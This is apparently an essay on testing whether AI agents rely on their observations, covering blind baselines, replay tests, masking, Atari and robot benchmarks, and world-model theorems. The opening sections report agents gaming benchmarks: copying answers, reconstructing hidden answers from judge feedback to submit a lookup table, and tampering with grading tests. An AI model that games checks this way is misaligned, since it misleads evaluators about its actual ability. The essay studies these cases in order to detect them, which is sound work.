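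On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, the auditing model missed 9 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest solutions, so the true amount of copying may be higher than reported.

The second-highest rate was 24 of 36 tasks, in a benchmark called AutoLab. The abstract describes it as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", but the detailed audit shows that the 24 are tasks with a shortcut available, whether or not the agent took it, so the rate doesn't measure how often agents cheated. In one of these tasks, the agent had to write a fast program for combining two tables of data, and it could have read the expected answers from a file. It wrote a genuine program without reading the file, so its score was legitimate despite the flaw in the benchmark.

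Shao and colleagues also constructed some cases to see whether their method would catch them. In one, a speed test ran each program on some inputs to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. An agent's program stored its results during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results is good programming practice, so the code didn't look suspicious. The fault was in the test, which could measure the computation only if the program repeated work it had already done.

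### A lookup table and a walker that knew one course

Agents can also arrive at canned answers through a long search. *EdgeBench* (Deyao Zhu, Xin Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours each. The agent works in one sealed environment and can repeatedly submit its work to a judge in another. The judge runs hidden tests and returns a score or comments. While building the tasks, the developers looked for ways to score well without doing the intended work, and they revised or dropped the affected tasks. They describe the findings as development diagnostics, not official results for any model.

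One task was to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder. The judge reported the size of the error on each hidden test case, and each report revealed a little about the answer. Over more than 400 submissions, an agent used these reports to reconstruct the answers. It could then submit a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission based on a model of the physics scored 0.165. Like the Brute's store of Atari moves, the table holds whatever scored well on one fixed test, so it can't predict a flow that the test didn't include.

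Another task was to train a controller for a simulated two-legged walker. The judge ran a single episode, always with the same random seed. One controller had a return of 301.5 in that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes that the agent ran in its own workspace.

By the replay argument, a fixed list of movements could have earned the same 301.5 from this judge. The walker may still have used its sensors, but in a way that suited only the one course it had practised on. The average of 12 shows that the controller didn't work in general, but not whether it used its sensors. For walking tasks like this one, *EdgeBench* now uses a hidden set of several seeds.

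Changing the seed isn't enough if the judge keeps only an agent's best result. In a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed seed from its program because more varied play gave it a better chance of a lucky game. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, and its mean was 484.

The developers also made the feedback less detailed and limited how often an agent can submit. They acknowledge that these measures don't rule out every attack of this kind.

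Shao and colleagues calculate $G$ for five cases. One is the fluid-flow task, where $G$ is 1.000 − 0.165 = 0.835, and a second case also comes from *EdgeBench*. Their finding that shortcuts added between 0.447 and 1.00 to a score is therefore partly a restatement of those diagnostics, and it describes a few striking cases, not a typical benchmark.

### Faulty graders and agents that search for faults

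The silent airline clerk and the empty summary got their scores without any strategy, while the lookup table took hundreds of submissions to build. Shao and colleagues rate the agent's strategy separately from the damage to the score, on a scale that runs from "none" through "passive" and "active" to "engineered", where the agent builds something to exploit the fault. The empty summary is rated "none", even though its score was as wrong as possible.

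A benchmark's makers can easily find graders that pass empty work by submitting an empty reply to every task before any real agent runs, then looking into each pass. Faults that appear only when an agent exploits them are harder to rule out, because the makers have to think of them first. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents had write access to the tests that graded them, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without completing any jobs. Running an agent that didn't tamper with the tests would not reveal this fault. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend repeating an audit whenever the agents or tasks change.

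There is some evidence that more capable agents find more of these faults. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable models generally cheated more.

NIST argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether the model's solution violated the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that the solution was unwelcome. That seems right for anyone who only wants to know what a score means, since neither the empty summary nor the lookup table is evidence of the ability being tested. But the difference between them matters to someone deciding whether to use the agent. If an agent returns an empty page, its owner will notice that it has failed at the job.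 An agent that works out the hidden answers has shown considerable skill, and it may do something similar with whatever measure its owner uses to check its work.

NIST points out that loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair, because they penalise a model that sticks to the intended task. On the original fluid-flow task, such a model would have scored at most 0.165.

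## Tests for dependence on the environment

The simplest tests measure how well an agent that cannot observe its environment can do on a benchmark, and the more demanding ones examine a particular agent. Running a program that never answers was enough to show, without access to a real agent, that an agent acting as an airline clerk can pass by staying silent. Testers can detect other solutions that ignore the environment only if they can change what the agent sees or examine its weights.

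### Agents that do nothing or act at random

The first baselines to run are an agent that takes no action and an agent that picks every action at random. Neither uses its observations, so if either passes, passing is not evidence that an agent responds to its environment.

A low score for these baselines means much less, because random movements rarely complete a task that takes coordination. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 simulated tasks for robot arms, 80 of which hide some information before the robot has to act on it. In one task, the robot sees a coloured cube and later has to pick out the matching cube from five. Random actions succeeded in one of 4,500 episodes across the benchmark.

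A version of π0.5 that the researchers trained on 14 of the tasks had a success rate of 21.1%, which looks high compared with that floor, even though the policy had no memory. It received only the current camera images and the arm's position, so once the cube was out of sight, its input no longer showed which colour to look for.

The researchers therefore calculated a second floor. If a task offers $k$ equally likely candidates, a robot that handles objects well but guesses which candidate is correct will succeed in $1/k$ of the episodes. On the seven tasks of this kind, guessing would give an average of 35.3 successes in 140 episodes, with a standard deviation of 5.1, and the policy succeeded in 33. It had apparently learned to move the arm but chose no better than chance.

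This second floor, $1/k$, is only a rough guide because it assumes that the robot always carries out its choice. A clumsy robot that remembered the colour could score the same as a skilful one that guessed. The benchmark also counts an episode as a success if the condition holds at any moment, so a robot that doesn't remember the colour might score above $1/k$ by trying several cubes, unless a wrong choice ends the episode.

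Baseline scores can also depend heavily on the setup. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) measured 63.1 points for random play in Bowling, but they list 23.1 from an earlier paper. Five of the six standard deep-learning agents they tested scored below the 63.1 points for random play. One of the two figures may be wrong, or the setups may differ, so it is safer to rerun the baseline than to copy it from another paper.

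### Replaying the agent's own actions

The next test needs a log of the agent's actions and the ability to start new episodes. The tester records the agent's actions in several episodes and replays each recording in a different, newly sampled episode. The tester then subtracts the replays' average score from the agent's.

Let $A$ be the list of actions that the agent produced in an episode, and let $e$ stand for everything that chance decided in that episode, including the start. If $e'$ is a new draw, the difference is

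$$U = \mathbb{E}\big[G(A;\, e)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G(A;\, e')\big]$$

If the agent ignores its observations, its list doesn't depend on the episode it came from. Moving the list to another episode then makes no difference on average, so $U$ is zero, even if the agent acts at random. If $U$ is above zero by more than chance can explain, the agent was fitting its actions to the episode and scoring higher because of it, which is useful dependence.

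In the corridor with six steps, for example, an agent that follows the lamp and then stays near that end always succeeds, but replaying its recorded lists of actions succeeds only half the time when the goal moves. The replays reveal that this agent uses the lamp, which the success check can't show. Replaying also avoids giving the network strange inputs, since the network isn't running.

The test fails if the episodes don't vary, because the replay then always matches the original. A large $U$ also doesn't show which observations the agent used, or how often. An agent that looks at the first picture, picks one of ten memorised routines and ignores everything after that could have a very large $U$.

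A tester can also search the recordings for a good blind policy by finding the list of actions that scores best across many starts. If the tester then scores that list on starts not used to choose it, the result is a lower bound on the best open-loop score.

### A policy trained without observations

A tester can also train a new agent as a blind baseline, using the original agent's training code but replacing some or all of the inputs with zeros. This requires the training setup and enough computing power, but not the original agent.

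*Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) did this for agents that navigate indoors. In the Matterport benchmark, the agent receives images of a real home and a written route, such as "walk past the bar and turn right". In THOR-Nav, it has to approach a fridge, a microwave or a rubbish bin in a simulated kitchen. The table gives success rates in buildings or rooms that the agents had not seen in training. Matterport has two columns, one for agents that always moved along the correct route during training, whatever they chose, and one for agents that went where their own choices took them.

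| Inputs | Matterport, correct route | Matterport, own choices | THOR-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text | 19.6% | 21.8% | 18.1% |
| Text only | 22.1% | 13.9% | 3.5% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% | 7.5% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Simple scripted baseline | 16.3% | 16.3% | 1.5% |

The best agent without images reached 22.1% on Matterport, slightly more than the 21.8% of the best agent with images. The full agent's score is therefore no evidence that it used what it saw in a new house. Someone who had trained the agents only in the second way would have found a gap of about eight points and attributed it to vision. A full agent's score should be compared with the highest score anyone has reached without images, regardless of how they trained the agent.

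Even the agents with neither images nor text did slightly better than the scripted baseline under the first kind of training. Like every agent, they still received their previous action and a signal showing which moves were possible. They could also learn habits from the training routes, such as not turning left immediately after turning right, or walking forward an average number of steps.

Thomason and colleagues also tested question answering. On one benchmark, an agent that received only the question was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the full agent and 19.8% for always giving the most common answer. Some answers can be guessed from the question because, for instance, half of the bathtubs in the data are grey. Another benchmark, IQUAD V1, has randomised scenes to prevent such guessing. On it, agents with only one of the inputs scored at most 43.5%, while the full agent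 scored 88.3% in new scenes. The second result is much better evidence that an agent needs to look at its environment.

The researchers recommend that papers report results with each input removed in turn, because many had removed only the images or only the text.

The same method can test for memory. Cherepanov and colleagues cite a comparison from a related project in which OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 42% of the time on five tasks without a memory module and 84% with one. The module helped, but the model would have met a 40% pass mark on those tasks without it.

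A high score for a blind baseline shows that the benchmark doesn't require the missing input, but not that the original agent ignored it. A low score may mean only that the blind agent was poorly trained.

### Masked, frozen and swapped observations

A tester can check whether a particular agent uses an input by altering that input while leaving the agent unchanged and letting the environment run normally. Masking replaces the input with a blank or a blur, freezing repeats one earlier image, and swapping supplies observations from another episode. The tester then looks for a change in the agent's actions or score.

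A change in actions is the weaker evidence because it shows dependence, but the new actions may work just as well. For example, the Pong network's choice among its three loops depended on the ball, but functional pruning showed that the choice did not affect the score.

If the score stays the same after masking, the agent usually didn't need that input to earn it. However, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that accuracy can survive the removal of an informative input if the remaining inputs carry the same information. A robot with two cameras may do well with either one covered and fail with both covered, so the tester also has to mask inputs in combination.

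A fall in score is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lost information it needed or may have received a picture unlike any in its training. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, accuracy fell much further when a network classified the altered images without having trained on them than when a new network was trained on them first. Most of the fall in the first case therefore occurred because the images were unfamiliar.

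Retraining on the altered inputs removes this problem but no longer tests the original model. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) objects that the retrained model is only a surrogate for the original, and that retraining takes a lot of computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still ranks retraining among the more defensible methods, although the computation required has limited it to small experiments. In work on agents, a model retrained on masked inputs would be called a blind baseline, and it has the same limits as other blind baselines.

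A maze experiment shows how strongly unfamiliarity can affect agents. In *Lights out*, Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a maze with one start and one goal, then withheld the agent's position in parts of it. The shortest route takes 34 steps and never changes, so an agent could learn to walk the hidden parts from memory. To prepare the agents, the researchers withheld the position for $N$ steps at a time during training. Agents trained with $N$ below 4 failed to reach the goal in time. Those trained with $N$ of 4 or more all reached it at least sometimes, and those with $N = 7$ took close to the shortest route.

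The maze and the missing information were the same for all of them. What differed was how well training had prepared them for gaps in their input. A tester who saw only the agents that failed might have concluded that the maze can't be solved without seeing those parts. (The experiment used three training runs for each value of $N$, which the researchers themselves consider too few for reliable statistics.)

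Swapping avoids part of the problem because each picture comes from a real episode, but the pictures no longer respond to the agent's actions. If a Pong agent receives the screen from another game of Pong, the paddle it sees won't move when the agent presses the button. This could disrupt an agent that only checks its own paddle.

Filling a masked area with realistic content can restore what the tester wanted to hide. *Towards Improved Input Masking* gives the example of a program that fills in a dog's masked snout with another snout.

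An alteration must also last long enough for the policy to observe it. The π0.5 policy on the memory benchmark carried out eight actions, over 0.8 seconds, each time it read the cameras. Freezing the picture only between two readings would not change its actions, whether or not it uses its images.

### Pairs that need different actions

A tester can also alter the environment, rather than the agent's inputs, so that a different action becomes correct. The cleanest version compares two episodes that differ in one feature, such as the colour of the corridor's lamp together with the position of the goal. Goal replacement in LIBERO changes the written instruction, so that a robot has to fetch a different object from a familiar scene.

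If no fixed list of actions succeeds in both episodes of a pair, and the test draws either one with equal probability, no blind policy can succeed more than half the time. The designer knows this limit without searching for the best blind policy. With $k$ equally likely versions, no two of which share a successful list, the limit is $1/k$. The designer must rule out lists that work for more than one version, such as the sweep from one end of the corridor to the other.

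If the versions differ only in the feature under test, a score above the limit shows that the agent uses that feature. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have noticed the feature but lacked the skill to act on it, or the new version may be unfamiliar in some other way.

### Breakout with a rearranged wall

In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) introduced the editable Atari games that Atrey and colleagues later used to check saliency maps. They trained two agents on Breakout, where clearing both levels scores 864 points. The agent trained for 10 million steps averaged 407 points, and the one trained for 50 million averaged 777. The researchers then used altered games to test three things that a person might expect of such players, with 30 trials per condition.

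The researchers first removed all the bricks except one. A player who can aim should hit the last brick quickly wherever it is. The median time to hit it was about 20 steps in some positions and about 400 in others, with no obvious pattern. The researchers suggest that the agents may have memorised a sequence of actions or learned only to keep the ball in play.

In the second test, the researchers launched the ball at different angles. Both agents did surprisingly well, and the one with more training cleared the level at least once in 30 trials from every angle except horizontal, where the ball bounces sideways for ever. One success in 30 is a weak standard, but an agent replaying a memorised list of actions would have missed most of these balls, so the result counts against the first of the researchers' two explanations.

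The third test concerned a famous tactic in which the player digs a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it and clears many bricks. The researchers built walls with a tunnel complete except for one brick. Neither agent aimed for the tunnel. One usually sent the ball to the right side of the screen and the other to the centre column, whatever the wall looked like.

So the same agent can use one part of the picture and ignore another. These agents apparently responded to the ball, and their scores depended on it, but they showed no sign of planning around the gaps in the wall. A single yes-or-no answer about whether they "respond to the environment" would have hidden this difference.

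### Simplified games

Delfosse and colleagues made over 200 altered versions of 33 Atari games by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs. Many of the changes make the game easier. The researchers argue that if an agent does worse in an easier game, it was probably relying on something it should not need, because greater difficulty can't explain the drop.

Pong is the clearest case. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is nearly as good a guide as the ball itself. In the altered version, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The table gives average scores before and after this change and two others. The people tested were ordinary players with 10 to 15 minutes of practice.

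| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent sometimes still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

DQN and PPO went from winning nearly every point in Pong to losing most of them, which would be expected if they had been tracking the opponent. Unfamiliar images are a weaker explanation here than in the same laboratory's test with an invisible opponent, because a paddle can appear at any height in ordinary play. The altered game is also still winnable, since another PPO agent, which received the objects on the screen as separate layers, scored 19 before the change and 17 after it.

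The agents were trained with sticky actions, which had the usual 25% chance of repeating the previous action, so they can't have succeeded by memorising a list of button presses. They were closed-loop, and their use of the screen helped them play, but they relied on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Their success therefore doesn't show that they can follow a ball.

The failures in Kangaroo probably have a different cause. The player controls a mother kangaroo who should climb to her baby but also earns points by punching monkeys on the way. The researchers say that agents put fighting enemies ahead of the rescue. Without monkeys, such an agent has nothing to do. It may have responded well to each monkey, so the drop to zero is better evidence that it had the wrong goal than that it ignored its observations.

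In Freeway, the change stops the cars that a player would normally have to watch. The earlier network that only pressed Up might do well in this version if no stopped car blocked its path. Passing a simplified game therefore doesn't prove that an agent responds to its environment, because the simplification may have removed the need to.

The researchers compared agents and people on one altered version of each of 15 games. People improved on 13, while IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen changes that hurt most agents and that they expected people to handle, so these counts don't measure how often agents fail. A wider set of changes to 17 games is better evidence, and every type of agent did worse on it overall. People were poor at both versions of Pong, so DQN and PPO fell to roughly a beginner's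 level in the altered game.

### Perfect scores that don't carry over to new mazes

The agents in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), failed in another way. They had perfect scores and relied on their observations, but they did badly in new mazes. In the game, two objects add a point each, two others subtract a point each, and a key worth 0.1 ends the episode. An agent that runs out of time after 200 steps loses a point. The highest possible reward is 2.1.

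Because a seed determines each maze, the researchers could train agents on some mazes and test them on others. These are the results for image-processing networks in the simplest version, an empty room of nine by nine cells:

| Number of training mazes | Reward on training mazes | Reward on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

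All four rows have the same perfect training score, so that score can't be used to detect the differences in the last column. In another experiment, the researchers gave each object in each training maze a 50% chance of having its value reversed, so that its appearance no longer showed whether to collect it. Agents still scored 2.1 on 100 such mazes, which they could only have done by memorising which objects were good in each maze.

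The researchers then checked whether the usual ways of adding randomness would reveal which agents had memorised their training mazes. They retested the agents on those mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Scores stayed high, even for agents that did badly on new mazes.

Recordings of one agent, trained on ten mazes, show how an agent can overfit and still recover from sticky actions. At one point it tried to go right, but the environment repeated its previous move and took it up instead. The agent stepped back down and tried again, which it could not have done by replaying a fixed list of actions. In a maze it had never seen, the same agent stayed near its starting corner until time ran out. Zhang and colleagues call what it had learned a "soft" lookup table, which stores what to do in and around the places the agent normally visits. A sticky action moves the agent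 only one cell, usually to a place the table still covers. Starting this agent far from those places in a familiar maze did confuse it, but on average random starts did not expose overfitting.

Sticky actions thus defend well against replayed lists but poorly against this kind of memorisation. The researchers recommend separate training and test sets even if the environment is noisy. But failure in new mazes means that what the agent learned to do with its observations works only where it trained, not that it ignored them.

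### Inspecting the agent's internals

A tester with access to the weights can extract a state machine, remove its branches or map the pixels that influence each action. In principle, these methods can establish more than any number of test runs, because they can cover situations that never came up in the runs. If every weight leading from the camera to the rest of the network were zero, the agent would ignore the camera in every situation.

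Trained networks are rarely that simple. An extracted machine covers only the situations in the recordings, and a map of important pixels doesn't show how the agent uses them. Functional pruning tests an explanation by editing the agent, so Delfosse and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that only altering the environment can expose the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent. Still, both methods require changing the agent or its environment and then scoring the agent again, which inspection alone doesn't do.

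### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose that $p$ is the best open-loop success rate on a test, and that each of $N$ episodes is a fresh, independent draw. A blind policy chosen in advance succeeds in any one of them with probability at most $p$, so the probability that it succeeds in all of them is at most $p^N$. To keep this below a limit $\alpha$, the tester needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln p}$$

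For $p = 0.5$, the smallest $n$ that keeps $p^n$ under the 1% limit is 7, since $0.5^7$ is about 0.8%. For $p = 0.9$, it is 44.

Researchers often try many policies and report the one that did best, for example by saving a copy of the network at regular intervals during training. If they try $M$ blind policies, the probability that at least one of them passes is at most $M p^N$, because it can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities. The required number of episodes becomes

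$$N \ge \frac{\ln(\alpha / M)}{\ln p}$$

| Best blind success rate | Episodes for one policy | Episodes for 1,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 7 | 17 |
| 90% | 44 | 110 |
| 99% | 459 | 1,146 |

At $p = 0.5$, trying a thousand policies instead of one requires only ten more episodes, whereas raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 requires 37 more even for a single policy. A designer usually gains more by making the test harder for blind policies than by running it longer.

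The calculation requires $p$, but most testers have only a lower bound. If the best blind policy they found succeeds half the time, but an undiscovered one succeeds 90% of the time, the undiscovered one has a 48% chance of passing seven episodes in a row. Pairs of episodes avoid this problem because the designer can prove the 50% limit.

The episodes must also be independent. A hundred runs of a deterministic game from the same start count as one episode. Fifty runs of a LIBERO task may count as only a few, because their starting positions differ too little for a person to notice.

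Requiring a perfect record also fails many good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 95% passes seven episodes in a row about 70% of the time, and 44 in a row 10% of the time. A better rule for $p = 0.5$ is to require 16 successes in 20 episodes. A blind policy meets this requirement at most 0.6% of the time, and the 95% agent almost always meets it.

### A short procedure and its cost

For a test scored by success or failure, a reasonable order of work is:

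1. Run an agent that does nothing and an agent that acts at random for 20 episodes each, and find out the reason for every pass.
2. Run the real agent on 20 fresh episodes, then replay each list of actions in a different fresh episode. If the replays do as well as the agent, its observations gained it nothing on this test.
3. Choose the feature that the agent is supposed to use, build pairs of episodes in which it changes the correct action, and require 16 successes in 20.
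4. If the claim is that a benchmark requires a particular input, train a new agent without that input and compare the scores.
5. If the results conflict, swap the agent's observations or inspect its internals to find out why.

The first three steps take 100 episodes, five times as many as a basic test of 20. On a real robot with two-minute episodes, that is a little over three hours, plus the time to reset the scene. Running this many episodes is more practical in simulation. Delfosse and colleagues ran about 18,000 games to evaluate 12 kinds of agent, and describe the individual runs as needing little compute.

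The fourth step takes as much computation as training the original agent. Training one PPO agent on an Atari game took four to six hours of GPU time, and training about 120 took 500 to 700 hours. Training a blind copy of a large language model is usually infeasible, so the tester has to withhold the information from the existing model and accept that it may fail because it isn't used to the information being missing. Building the pairs takes little computation but a lot of a designer's time, because the designer has to work out which actions each version requires and check that no single list of actions satisfies both.

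## What success across many tasks can prove

A fixed list of actions fails once a test requires different actions in different episodes. Several recent theorems support part of a broader claim, that an agent which succeeds in enough different situations must work in a particular way internally, perhaps by predicting what its actions will do and planning accordingly. But for at least one of these theorems, an agent can do everything the proof relies on while ignoring almost everything it observes.

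### Lookup tables

A lookup table stores an action for every history of observations an agent could receive. The philosopher Ned Block discussed a machine of this kind in 1981. Over a fixed number of steps, a table can copy any deterministic policy exactly, so the two would get the same score on any number of tasks.

What excludes such tables in practice is their size. With 10 possible observations and 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ full histories. The table also needs rows for the shorter histories, because the agent has to act at every step:

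$$10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^{20} \approx 1.11 \times 10^{20}$$

A computer that wrote a billion rows per second would take about 3,500 years to fill it.

However, the table needs rows only for histories that occur in the test. By the replay argument, a deterministic game with one fixed start takes only 20 rows, which amount to a list of 20 actions. Fifty fixed starts take at most 1,000 rows. Size is therefore a good argument against a lookup table only when the test can produce far more histories than anybody could store. The Brute's tree was a partly filled table of this kind.

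A lookup table fails differently from an open-loop policy. Its actions depend on its observations, so it can beat both the best open-loop score and a replay of its own actions in a new episode. It fails on histories that have no row in the table. The "soft" lookup tables of Zhang and colleagues failed similarly in new mazes.

### The agent structure problem

Some researchers have asked whether a general theorem rules out such cases. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, starts from a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of possible states. Wentworth hopes to show that such a system very probably contains, as fairly separate parts, a model of the world and a search process that takes in a goal and returns a plan for reaching it. A proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts would not be enough, because the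 question is about its internal structure.

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) describes how such a theorem might work. One would run every possible policy in every environment of some varied class, discard the policies that score too low, and ask what the rest have in common. The ideal result would give the minimum agent structure a policy must have, based on its size, how long it ran and how well it did.

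Altair suggests two ways to rule out lookup tables. One is to limit the length of a policy's description, since a table is roughly the longest way to describe any behaviour. The limit can't be too strict, because a ten-line program can't do much. The other way is to add environments until the table doesn't have enough rows to cover them.

Testing an agent on more varied tasks doesn't help if one simple rule solves them all. An agent that follows the left wall will get out of every maze without loops. It uses its observations to sense the wall, but it needs no map or plan. Beating the best open-loop score is therefore no evidence of the structure Altair is looking for.

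Neither Wentworth nor Altair had a theorem. Altair's group, which worked on the problem part-time in early 2024, had no conjecture either, because nobody had defined "agent structure" precisely enough for a statement about it to be true or false.

The comments on Wentworth's post show why this is hard. One commenter describes a program that repeatedly samples possible models of the world and adjusts its plan slightly after each, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence. In the long run, it should reach the same plan as a program that first settles on a model and then plans, but it never stores an overall model of the world. The commenter concedes that the most efficient version might still keep modeling and planning separate.

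Another proposed counterexample is a nuclear bomb, which reliably changes distant objects without modelling anything. One suggested reply is to require that the system's actions depend on its starting situation, which would exclude a bomb because it does the same thing everywhere. That requirement also excludes open-loop policies, at least when the starting situations vary.

### Changing what the actions do

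Kenton and colleagues (2022) instead define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the same idea and gives the example of a firm that changes its prices when supply or demand changes.

A fixed action sequence is not an agent by this definition. If somebody swapped the left and right buttons, a recording of a good game of Bowling would repeat the same button presses and probably play badly, as would the Bowling network that ignored the screen.

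Many closed-loop controllers fail as well. Suppose an installer mistakenly connects a thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat leaves it on. The thermostat responds to changes in temperature, but it doesn't change its rule when the effect of its action is reversed.

Allowing a system to retrain can also change whether it counts as an agent. If its makers trained the Bowling network again with the buttons swapped, it would presumably learn a new sequence, so the network and its training algorithm together might count as an agent even though the finished network does not. Richens and Everitt consider only adaptation without retraining. They also assume that the agent knows what has changed, which makes the task easier. An agent that had to discover the change itself would need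 at least the same knowledge.

### Agents that cope with changed environments

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model represents which variables influence which others, and so what would happen after intervening on them. The changes set a variable to a new value or relabel its values, and they can be mixed at random.

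The proof locates the points at which the agent changes its mind. For example, suppose an agent has to predict whether a patient will fall ill, and it scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A tester wants to find out the probability $p$ that a patient falls ill without a vaccine. The tester tells the agent that a share $q$ of the patients went without it and that the others are certain to stay healthy. The probability of illness is then $qp$, and the best prediction changes from "healthy" to "ill" when

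$$qp = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the agent switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ is 0.8.

The tester can repeat this with vaccinated patients, this time mixed with patients who are certain to fall ill. If the agent switches at $q = 0.556$, a vaccinated patient has a 10% chance of illness. The difference between 80% and 10% is the effect of the vaccine, because the tester specified who received it rather than just observing who had. By combining enough such questions, the tester can work out the causal model of everything that affects the score.

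If an agent always decides optimally, the recovered model is exact, except in finely balanced special cases. If the agent's expected score can fall short of the best possible by up to $\delta$, the model's probabilities contain an error that grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Weak causal links may then be impossible to detect.

The theorem shows that the agent's decisions depend on what it knows about the change. In the vaccine example, the agent never sees a patient, so its decisions don't depend on observations in the usual sense. To decide well without being told about the change, it would have to infer the change from what it observed.

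The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions and classifications, which excludes a robot's movements or a player's button presses. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such actions, but they don't prove it.

### Agents that achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers actions that change the environment. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The paper assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic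 policy.

Under these assumptions, one can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone. These are the chances that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and they are what Richens and colleagues call a world model. If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, then for $n > 1$

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

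The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, a robot is in a room with a lever that opens a hatch with unknown probability $p$. The robot commits to one of two goals by stepping left or right, then pulls the lever 100 times. If it stepped left, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most $k$ times. If it stepped right, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 0, it should step right, because the hatch will almost certainly open at least once. When $k$ is 100, it has to step left.

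A good robot switches from right to left somewhere in between. If $p$ is 0.3, a perfect robot steps right for every $k$ up to 29 and left from 30 onwards. Someone who knows the robot's first step under each goal can therefore estimate $p$ without touching the lever. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

Each pull counts as two subgoals, one for reaching and pulling the lever and one for the outcome, so 100 pulls plus the first step make a goal with $n = 201$. If $p$ is 0.3 and the robot achieves at least 90% of the best possible success probability, the error is at most about 0.05. With 25 pulls, it is at most about 0.10.

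No similar result holds for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals one step ahead even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

Few real agents are competent at every goal of a given length. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using agents trained on random behaviour in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee worthless. A simplified version of their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a very small environment.

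### What "contains a world model" means here

The theorem holds for any policy, including one stored in a table. A table can be optimal on the lever goals with only 101 first steps, one for each value of $k$ from 0 to 100. When $p$ is 0.3, the first 30 entries are "right" and the other 71 are "left", and the point where they change encodes $p$. Such a table contains a world model in the theorem's sense, although we wouldn't say it understands levers.

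This time, the table would easily fit on a phone. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so a table of first steps for all of them would have 202,000 rows.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. By Wentworth's standard, this would not solve the agent structure problem, because the proof establishes nothing about separate parts inside the agent. Wentworth also rules out solutions that assume an environment with no hidden state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term "world model" to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one.

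The theorem still improves on the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often take to mean that every good controller must contain a model of the system it controls. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in the 1970 theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state. By that standard, the Freeway network that only pressed Up would have a model of the traffic.

### An optimal agent that doesn't look

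The robot's first step has to depend on the goal, because a robot that ignored its instructions, as some of the LIBERO policies did in familiar scenes, would take the same first step for every $k$ and fail at some of the goals. The theorem therefore proves that the agent's actions depend on its goal. It is less obvious whether they have to depend on anything the agent observes afterwards.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that, for the goals in the proof, the robot can move completely at random after its first step. These goals have no time limit, so the robot will sooner or later reach the lever and pull it 100 times. Its chance of success is exactly the same as if it had walked straight there. The table of 202,000 first steps, followed by random moves, would therefore be optimal on every goal the proof uses.

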